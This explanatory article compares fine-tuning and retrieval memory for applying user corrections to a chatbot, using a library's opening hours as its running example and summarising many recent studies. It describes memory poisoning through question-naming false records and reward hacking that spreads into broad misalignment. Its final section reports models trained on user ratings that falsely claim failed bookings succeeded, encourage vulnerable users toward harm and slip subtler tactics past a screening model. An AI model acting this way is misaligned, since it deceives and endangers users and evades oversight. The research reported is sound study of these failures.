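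None of the three specialised systems consistently beat a plain retrieval baseline, which stored the raw conversations and searched them by matching words or comparing vectors. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, Qwen3-8B did better with no memory than with any of the three systems.

Ai and colleagues give two explanations. First, the designers had tailored their systems to earlier tests, which mostly measured recall of facts from long conversations. On one such dataset, the specialised systems beat plain retrieval by word matching. Second, the systems stored lessons about how to do a task, such as "your summaries of court cases leave out the sentence", in the same way as facts to look up, such as "the user lives in Leeds".

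The memory systems were also slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to process the material for one task, and Mem0 couldn't finish some of the sets with long inputs in a reasonable time. In the legal and academic tasks, performance fluctuated as feedback accumulated instead of steadily improving.

The simulated users may have given more helpful feedback than real ones would, since they had access to the reference answers or grading criteria. Human annotators found it hard to tell the simulated comments from human ones, but convincing comments can still be unusually well informed. But MemoryBench is harder than the library's problem, because its test tasks differ from those that received feedback, while the library only needs to recall one fact when someone asks for it again.

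### Corrections that the model ignores

Even when the search finds the correction, the model may instead follow an outdated page retrieved alongside it. Shepard (2026) studied this problem in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*.

The study is mainly about a way to save computing time. A company can have a model process a long document once, save the resulting internal state (a precomputed memory), and reuse it for every question about the document. When a fact changes, the company can either reprocess the document or supply a correction alongside the saved memory.

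Shepard gave Llama-3.1-8B texts of about 6,000 tokens in which one fact was out of date, along with a sentence correcting it. Each question required combining two facts. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from an updated text and incorrectly from the old one, so the results show how often the correction fixed a known error. A single correction in ordinary prose fixed the error about 34% of the time. When the correction was one of 512 updates, most of them about other facts, the figure fell to 9%. Searching the updates and showing the model only the most relevant ones raised it to 23.5%. The search always ranked the right update first, so the remaining failures came from the model, not from retrieval.

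These results also matter for ordinary RAG, because a single correction worked no better when the model reread the old text than when it used the saved reading. Questions that depended on one fact, like the library question, were easier, and a single correction worked on 41% to 63% of them, depending on the test.

On the questions requiring two facts, a correction that stated only the new fact worked 44% of the time, while one that included the question it answered worked about 93% of the time. The library could therefore store "When does the library close on Fridays? It closes at 6" instead of "Closing time is now 6".

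But the same wording also made the model more likely to accept false updates. When Shepard inserted a wrong value in a sentence that named the question, the model adopted it 88% of the time, compared with about 1% when there was no update. Naming the question would therefore also help anyone planting a false record.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may handle contradictions better. In a limited check, wording had the same effect on Qwen3-8B, with higher success rates. Shepard tested the wording with only one update present, so its effect when there are hundreds of updates is unknown. The study's advice is to rebuild the memory when facts change and use separate corrections only until then. For the library, that means correcting the web page.

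### What the model learned against what it retrieves

Even after someone corrects the page, the retrieved closing time might conflict with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from a conflict between two retrieved passages, such as the correction and the old page. It also describes conflicts within the weights, which can make a model give different answers when the same question is worded differently.

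Earlier experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether models follow trained or retrieved knowledge. When a passage contradicted their training, models in one experiment kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while models in another gave the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the passages explain the difference. The first experiment swapped names in existing text, which left clues that something was wrong, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

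Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each model received one sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer in three situations. The last column covers only 100 of the questions.

| Model | Sentence placed before the question | Sentence shown after the model's own answer | Model told to use its own knowledge |
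|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A retrieved correction normally reaches the model before it answers, as in the first column, so current models should usually follow it when nothing else in the context contradicts it. The smaller Qwen3-8B behaves similarly. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) found that when a passage contradicted the answer Qwen3-8B had learned in training, the model favoured the passage's answer in 88% of cases on one dataset and 98% on another.

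Models resist more when they know a subject well. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.7% of the best known. This should help a town library, whose opening hours probably appear rarely in training data. But opening hours also change, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a 2025 keynote, reports that models are harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts, and that this predicts resistance better than a subject's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, but most of the questions in that test concerned facts that never change.

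The instruction had the largest effect. All five models gave the false answer every time when they were instructed to answer only from the document. An operator can therefore make a chatbot follow its feedback memory closely, but the chatbot will then follow false records too.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested ways for a model to weigh a retrieved passage against its own knowledge. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,250 questions with passages they had altered, for example by swapping names or dates. With ordinary RAG, it answered 63% correctly. Telling it to use the passage unless it conflicted with established facts raised this to 73.5%. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when the model wrote out the passage's answer and its own, found the claim on which they differed, and then decided. In a harsher test that inserted common misconceptions into the context,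 ordinary RAG scored only 15%.

Such checks work when training has given the model reliable information to compare with the passage. Training may supply the fact that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but it can't supply this library's Friday closing time, so a false "10" would look as plausible as a true "6". If the operator also tells the model to prefer what it learned in training, it may reject the true correction and go back to guessing 8.

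### Storing only tested corrections

A system can instead check each correction before saving it. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) does this for AI agents that write code, mathematical proofs and database queries. When an action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes and tries each from a copy of the original situation. A program such as a test suite or proof checker scores the results. The system saves a change only if it clearly improves the score, and records the original action, the improved one, the test results and the conditions under which the change applies.

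On a later task, the agent first drafts an action. The system then looks for up to three records whose conditions fit, and a small trained selector picks one or none. The language model's weights stay fixed.

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the memory improved two kinds of agent on all 12 benchmarks, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Testing the suggestions was important to this result. On a smaller group of tasks, the complete system raised the two agents' scores by 18.5 and 8.2 points, but storing untested suggestions raised them by only 5.2 and 2.1.

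The conditions recorded with each correction also mattered. Suppose an agent writes a database query for people aged "at least 18" but leaves out those who are exactly 18. The tested correction is to include them, but applying it to a request for people "strictly above 18" would create a new error. On tasks designed to resemble old ones in this misleading way, using the memory caused harm in 11.8% of cases. This rose to 34.2% when Pu and colleagues removed the conditions.

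The corrections in COUNTERMEM come from the system's own experiments, not from users, and the method needs a program that can test them. Running a program can't test a claim about Friday's closing time, and the closest equivalent is to compare the claim with an official timetable or have a librarian approve it. Pu and colleagues also didn't compare their trained selector with a simple fixed rule, so it is unclear how much the option to skip the memory contributed.

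### Retiring old records

A correction can become false after the system saves it. If the library extends its Friday hours to 7 and another visitor reports this, the store will contain both times. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a one-line memory looks the same whether or not newer information has replaced its source, so an agent won't learn of the change unless it checks.

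Similarity search can't identify the current record, because both records match a question about Friday roughly equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Across 468 questions about the current situation, a standard vector search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Choosing the more recent of the top two results put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

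But the old version usually stayed in the context, where it could still mislead the model. Murshed compared two systems that always ranked the same statement first, but only one of them also kept outdated statements. When the context showed no dates, keeping the old versions lowered the accuracy of the two models tested by 29.5 and 65.6 points. Removing old versions from the context is therefore safer than just ranking them lower.

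To replace an outdated record with a correction, the system has to recognise that both concern the same fact. Replacing the most similar stored record, if it was similar enough, put the current version first for 85.9% of questions. This fell to 51.3% when later statements used short forms of names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A program that matched the short forms to a list of full names raised the figure to 71.4%, and to 83.1% when it also matched names in users' questions. A library's records could have a similar problem if they referred to the same place as "the library", "the Mill Street branch" and "your place".

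Overwriting an old record is also risky because a mistaken match can destroy a correct record, for example by replacing the Friday hours with the Saturday hours. A system can instead mark the old record as retired and keep it out of ordinary searches. *MEMOIR* (2026) proposes doing this when two records have a similarity of at least 0.85, a simple program detects a contradiction, and a judge model supports the replacement in response to at least two of three prompts. This rule has not yet been tested at full scale. The search also has to use the marks. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marked old facts as invalid but ignored the marks in its default search.

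Other records may depend on the one that changed. For example, the chatbot may have noted that Friday at 7 was a good time to return books because closing time was 8. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that links each record to the information behind it. When new information replaces a record, the system follows these links and can label the dependent records as needing verification or as useful only for questions about the past.

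Sometimes new information makes a stored fact out of date without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant asked to plan the week's commute should not suggest cycling. The best model tested answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often retrieved the new information without acting on it. At the library, a notice that the heating has failed and the building is shut this week should override every stored closing time, even though it mentions none of them.

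Telling the chatbot that a record is wrong may not remove it either. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved users' claims in their notes and later wrongly relied on them. Asking an agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two requests to edit the notes reduced later failures from about 36% to 30%, but left roughly three quarters of the saved claims in place. A librarian who wants to remove a false closing time should delete the record directly from the store.

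## How the two methods compare in reliability

Suppose the library applies the visitor's correction to two copies of its chatbot. It fine-tunes one copy on the correction and gives the other a feedback memory that contains it. Staff could then ask five questions about each copy:

1. Does it say that the library closes at 6 on Fridays?
2. Does it still get this right when a visitor words the question differently, or asks something that depends on the answer, such as whether 7 on Friday is too late to return a book at the desk?
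3. Does it still give 8 as the closing time from Monday to Thursday?
4. Can it still do everything else it could do before?
5. If the correction turns out to be false, can staff remove it?

Retrieval does better on the last two. On the first three, the result depends mostly on how well the search works and how the developer prepares the training examples.

### Whether the correction takes effect

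In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on three models with about 7 billion weights each. They tested the models on events from 2024, which were too recent to be in the training data. The researchers collected descriptions of the events from Wikipedia and had two other models write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions that required combining facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

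| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Original model | 28–33% |
| Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text | 32–39% |
| RAG with the same text | 65–75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 81–88% |

The last row overstates how well fine-tuning would work for a user's correction. The models in that row were trained on thousands of questions about the same events and had an extra output layer for choosing between the options. A company that receives one correction has no such questions unless it writes some. Fine-tuning on the plain text, which is closer to training a chatbot on the library's web page, added only 4 to 7 points.

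In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They updated five models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, on 283 findings from cancer research in 48 weekly batches. Each finding compared two treatments, and the basic question was whether the first was better than the second, worse or no different. Continued fine-tuning raised the average score on this question by 49 points, while keyword search raised it by 11.

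The main reason is that the search put the right study in its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers added the correct evidence to the context themselves, scores rose by 20 to 50 points, depending on the question type. A small library's store of short corrections should be much easier to search than medical research, so its results would probably be closer to those of Yang and colleagues.

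Retrieval also depends on the quality of the stored text. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 general-knowledge questions. Accurate passages reduced the gap between the models from 44 points to 1.4, so even the weakest did well. But when the passages contained contradictions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% to 56%, and it did worst when the contradictions fell between subtle and obvious.

Reliability may also depend on whether the model has an old fact to replace. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tested models that read both text and images. The models did worse on changed facts than on entirely new ones when they were given the relevant information in context, but they learned changed facts more easily than new ones when they were trained. The library's correction could be a changed fact or a new one, because the chatbot may have learned an old closing time or may have guessed.

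### Rewordings and consequences

Models can usually do more with a fact in their context than with one learned through plain fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, showed this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information in both ways. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options.

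The model answered almost every question correctly with the whole dataset in context, but almost none after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. After fine-tuning, it always chose the names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Researchers call this failure to learn a fact in both directions the reversal curse.

The model also drew simple logical conclusions, such as "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", much more reliably when the premises were in its context than when it had been fine-tuned on them. The gap was smaller for a large set of connected facts about 110 invented categories, where fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some facts, perhaps because other sentences in the training data supported the reversals.

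These experiments had no search step, because the researchers put all the documents, or a large sample of them, in the context. They therefore show how well a model can use a correction once the system has retrieved it.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the facts in context and write rewordings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning then did nearly as well as giving the model the facts in context, and on some other tests it did better. For the library, the extra examples might include "On which day does the library close at 6?" and "Is 7 on Friday too late to return a book at the desk?"

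Without such examples, the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as questions differ more from the original wording. The table shows the average change in score, in points, for each question type in the MedKIT experiment.

| Type of question | Continued fine-tuning | Keyword retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | +49 | +11 |
| Same comparison, reworded | +36 | about 0 |
| Treatments in reverse order | +19 | about 0 |
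| Open-ended comparison | about 0 | about 0 |
| Treatment recommendation | about 0 | about 0 |

The models learned to repeat a finding but not to recommend treatments in line with it. Two other methods, which look up stored corrections, gained 46 and 51 points on the original question but almost nothing on the reworded one. A feedback memory can fail in the same way if its search depends too heavily on the exact wording.

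Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, got much better results by preparing the training examples more carefully. They give the model a new fact in context and have it write questions for which the fact might be useful. The model answers these with the fact still in view, then trains to give the same answers without it. This is a form of self-distillation. The researchers measure how much of the context's benefit remains:

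$$\text{consolidation rate} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{\text{score with the fact in context} - \text{original score}}$$

Suppose the library's chatbot answers 20% of questions about Friday correctly, 90% with the correction in context, and 76% after training on the correction. Training then achieves (76 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 80%, of the improvement that comes from having the correction in context.

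Zhang and colleagues taught a model with 14 billion weights 50 facts, one after another. The better version of their method had a final consolidation rate of 88.9% across direct questions, rewordings and questions that required a further inference, compared with 28.5% for the best of the older editing methods. The average rate immediately after each fact's own update was 91.3%, so early facts mostly survived later updates.

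However, the researchers chose facts that didn't conflict and wrote contexts they knew would help. The method also did worse on harder material. When two models learned the documentation for 15 programming packages at once, consolidation rates ranged from 47% to 74%.

### Overgeneralisation

A correction can also change the model's behaviour in situations where it shouldn't apply. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations. One was to answer certain Python questions with only code. They then tested the model on questions where the feedback applied and on others where it didn't, including closely related ones such as a question about C++ libraries.

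The first score below measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, so lower is better.

| Method | Where the feedback applied | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the context | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the context, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
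| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on revised and original answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the context caused about as much overgeneralisation as DPO, even though it did not change the model's weights. The comparison slightly overstates the problem for retrieval, because the model received the feedback with every question. A RAG system would leave the feedback out of most unrelated conversations, but it could still retrieve a rule meant for Python when the user asks about C++.

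C3PO, the researchers' own method, trains on examples of where feedback should not apply as well as where it should. GPT-4 writes questions of both kinds, and a general dataset supplies unrelated ones. The loss is:

$$L_{\text{C3PO}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar, but doesn't apply})$$

The DPO term favours answers that follow the feedback over the model's original ones. The last two terms use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate supplied answers. Here those are the model's own original answers, so these terms discourage changes to them. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each term. The library could use the same idea by training on "6" for Friday together with the existing correct answers for Thursday and Saturday.

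Current models still have trouble judging when a stored preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair had the same request and stored preference, but the preference should have affected only one answer. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In the first, they have plenty of credit. In the second, they can afford only the coffee from a self-serve urn, but Claude told them to skip it and visit another shop later.

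The models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and answered both appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3%. When they chose from four ready-made replies instead, they got both right in 24% to 66% of pairs. A stricter instruction reduced misuse in the multiple-choice test but had much less effect on written answers. Lu and colleagues put the preference directly in the context with 15 other memories, so the errors didn't come from retrieval. Another model judged the written answers. The situations were deliberately difficult, so misuse is probably less common in everyday conversations.

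Retrieval can make the problem worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved stored details even for completely unrelated requests, and that models then gave those details too much attention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions and did not consistently prefer answers that used stored memories about them. Automatic evaluators favoured those answers more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on such evaluators could make a chatbot bring up old preferences too often.

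Fine-tuning a model on even a single fact can lead it to apply that fact in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* describes this as a "priming" effect.

### Forgetting

A feedback memory can't cause forgetting in the strict sense, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the MedKIT experiment, retrieval had a negligible effect on general abilities. With continued fine-tuning, models lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates as new ones arrived, and their general behaviour and ability to follow required formats declined by 3.5% to 5.6%. Directly editing selected weights was riskier still, with one such method reducing scores on open-ended comparisons by as much as 59 points.

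How much fine-tuning weakens a model's existing abilities depends heavily on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, then tested their other abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by weakening older abilities, especially when the new skill was mathematics.

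The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models, where the measurements were noisier.

To see why reinforcement learning changes a model less, suppose the library's chatbot can give the Friday closing time in two correct ways. The probabilities below are invented.

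| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning on "18:00" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6 pm" | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "18:00" | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "8 pm" | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove the error. Reinforcement learning rewards either correct answer and keeps "6 pm" three times as likely as "18:00", as it was before. Supervised fine-tuning also forces the model to switch to the format in the training example. The divergence of the new probabilities $q$ from the old ones $p$ is:

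$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is $0.75\log(0.75/0.30) + 0.25\log(0.25/0.10)$, or about 0.92, for reinforcement learning and $\log(1/0.10)$, or about 2.30, for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning finds the fully successful solution with the smallest divergence.

Fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the training answers are close to what the model would already say. Reinforcement learning also learns from failures, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do, but tests showed that this doesn't explain its advantage. Training only on the model's own successful answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding wrong answers from another model to supervised training didn't help. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels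 chosen to minimise divergence from the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

This explanation is incomplete. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied the same 3-billion-weight model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal workings than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. It also found that KL divergence alone didn't fully predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models.

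Reinforcement learning also needs the model to produce a good answer sometimes. It can train an occasionally brief chatbot to be brief more often, but it can't teach a chatbot a correct answer, such as 6, that the chatbot never gives, because there is nothing to reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem by putting the correction in the context first, so that the model can produce the right answer in its own words.

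Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old material into the training data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the model's own answers to earlier tasks for this. In the hardest test, training on one task after another without these answers lowered scores on the earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. With answers equal to 10% of the data mixed in, the drop was 0.65 points, and with 1% it was 2.3 points.

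After the 50 updates in the Cortex experiment, the model kept 99.8% of its original performance on other questions. But results can vary sharply between similar methods. When Zhang and colleagues taught another model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, two versions of their method were about equally successful, but one kept 95% of the model's performance on other tests and the other only 23%. A developer therefore has to test each new set of weights, even if the method has worked before.

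### Changes in wider behaviour

Tests of knowledge and skill can miss changes in how a model behaves. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one model and 92 of another with the originals. Although the training tasks were not necessarily harmful, the fine-tuned models on average behaved more riskily in many categories, but more safely on copyright.

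Some very narrow training has had broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on insecure computer code made models behave badly in many other areas, and training on 19th-century bird names made a model act as if it lived in that century.

Those models learned from examples of behaviour. Researchers study the effects of factual claims with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated texts that present a claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that this often but not always makes a model treat the claim as a genuine belief.

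Even then, the new belief may not control what the model does. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the models could cheat. In earlier work, models that learned to cheat this way had become misaligned more broadly, and Jose and Stastny hoped the documents would break the link between cheating and other bad behaviour.

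The models described reward hacking more favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the reinforcement learning itself prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably shape later behaviour when they create new associations, but have unpredictable effects when they are meant to override existing ones. A model may therefore repeat a correction accurately when asked about it and still act on what it learned earlier.

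Beliefs that a model learns in training can also affect topics the training didn't mention. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The political shift was weaker on more distant topics, but it still affected results on a task that measured gender bias. Training on false information may do a different kind of damage. *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports experiments in which such training made it harder to use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones.

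One remark about opening hours is unlikely to have effects like these, because the experiments used many documents or conversations that all pushed in the same direction. The experiments are more relevant to a company that trains on thousands of corrections with a common theme.

### Undoing a correction

Deleting a record from the store, not just from the current context, removes it from retrieval at once. Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, reports a test on 44 conversations in which a user had replaced earlier information. When the researchers left the outdated line out of the context for one turn, it came back on the next turn in 31 cases. When they retracted it in the stored memory, it never came back. When removing a false correction, staff also have to delete any summaries or other records based on it.

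Removing one user's influence from the weights is much harder. The company can restore a version from before the correction, but this loses every later improvement. It can retrain that version without the user's data, which takes time and money and requires new tests. Or it can try machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of selected data while preserving everything else.

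Unlearning first requires the developer to identify what the model should forget, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out. This is difficult with user feedback because a correction may have entered training as a rewritten answer, or a rating may have changed a reward model that then scored thousands of other answers.

Current unlearning methods also often fail to remove information completely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when researchers reworded a question or translated it into another language. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered private information from models' scores for possible next tokens, without further training or access to their internal workings.

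Stronger suppression can damage related knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to stop answering questions about particular subjects. Scores on related facts fell by about 9 to 20 points out of 100, while accuracy on a general reasoning test fell by no more than 3.3 points. They add that a model may retain the knowledge even after it stops giving the old answers. If the library tried to make its chatbot unlearn a false Friday closing time, the chatbot might become less reliable about Thursday and still give the false time when someone asked in French.

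If each correction is kept in a separate set of added weights, a developer could in principle undo it by leaving out that set. Stephan and colleagues didn't test this, but they trained two such sets on different pieces of feedback and added them together, with almost no loss in how well the model followed either. Undoing a correction would be less straightforward with Cortex, which trains each new set on top of the earlier ones.

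### Combining the two methods

A hybrid system can first retrieve a correction from a feedback memory and later train it into the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends this order because knowledge in weights is hard to edit or delete. An agent would keep what it learns in an external store and test it there, and only patterns that repeatedly proved correct would enter the weights. If the weights later conflicted with new evidence, the agent would write the conflicting knowledge out as text again so that someone could inspect and fix it.

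Researchers have tested parts of this process. *Where Should Experience Live?* (2026) describes an image-recognition system that moves information into its slowest-changing memory only after enough consistent evidence has built up. Cortex shows that a language model can absorb much of the benefit it already gets from having a text in context. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) combines both kinds of memory. A separate network turns each user's past sessions into a small set of added weights, while a store keeps the exact wording. The weights captured patterns across many sessions, and the store supplied details that the weights couldn't reliably preserve.

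Training can also improve how a model uses its context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned once on documents about many invented facts, each stating its fact at the start. The aim was to make the model treat any new fact in its prompt as if it had learned it in training. On some tests, this worked almost as well as training on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. Such a model could make a feedback memory work better, but it might also believe false records more readily.

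None of these experiments followed real users' corrections from a retrieval store into the model's weights, so it is unclear how much successful use is enough to show that a correction is true. A chatbot could repeat a false closing time in many seemingly successful conversations before anyone complained. Once a correction has been trained into the weights, deleting its record from the store no longer removes it.

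The library has little reason to take that risk with its Friday hours, which may change and are easy to store as text. Training makes more sense for a general habit, such as asking which branch a visitor means, if many corrections support that habit and it is unlikely to become outdated.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Often, with well-prepared examples; plain text alone does little | Usually, if the search finds the record and nothing contradicts it |
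| Reaches rewordings and consequences | Poorly by default; much better with varied examples | Well once the record is in context, but the search may miss it |
| Stays out of unrelated cases | Needs examples of where the correction doesn't apply | Models often overuse stored preferences |
| Leaves other abilities intact | Varies by method; on-policy data and replay help | Yes, because the weights don't change |
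| Can be undone | Difficult; unlearning is often incomplete | Yes, by deleting the record and anything based on it |

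## Drift caused by honest feedback

A chatbot that learns from ratings can get worse even if every user is honest. Suppose a library never waives fines, and a visitor tells its chatbot why a book is three weeks late and asks whether the fine will be waived. If the chatbot replies "I'm sure they'll understand", the visitor will probably press thumbs-up and learn the truth at the desk, after the rating has been recorded. If it replies "No, you'll have to pay", the visitor may press thumbs-down out of annoyance. Both ratings are sincere, but training on them makes the chatbot more reassuring and less accurate. Some visitors are also easier to sway than others. A newcomer might believe a reassurance that someone who has paid fines before would reject.

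Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Repeated updates can make it worse. After the first update, reassuring answers are a little more common, so more of them receive ratings, and the next update starts from a chatbot that already favours them. Drift is the unintended change in behaviour that builds up over such updates.

### Simulated users who reward harm

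Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early and extreme test of this, with models that are now outdated. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and rated the conversations, and the researchers then fine-tuned it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

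| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Travel booking | A conversation with no mention of an error (the booking tool had failed, but users couldn't see this) | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking |
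| Advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking | The pleasant experience that followed the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made that choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, without any instruction in the training to lie or encourage drug use. The model's answers varied at random, so some were slightly more encouraging than others. Those earned better ratings, so training made them more likely, and the next round's answers varied from that new starting point. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights changed in a similar way.

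Because most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit, the researchers also split users in the therapy setting into a vulnerable group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded sound advice. The model received background information about each user that hinted at their group. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest appropriately. It did so even when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

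An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 70% of sound answers and 20% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to 30% of sound answers and 90% of harmful ones.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rate of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 21.4% |
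| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4% |

Targeting vulnerable users gives the best average, but only by 1.2 points. It triples the rate of thumbs-up in those users' conversations, so training strongly rewards changing the model's behaviour there and gives no reward for changing it elsewhere. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

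Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm. Training on harmful ratings often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

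The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training, which helped more, but unevenly. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model often missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it let through. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and almost never decided against giving it.

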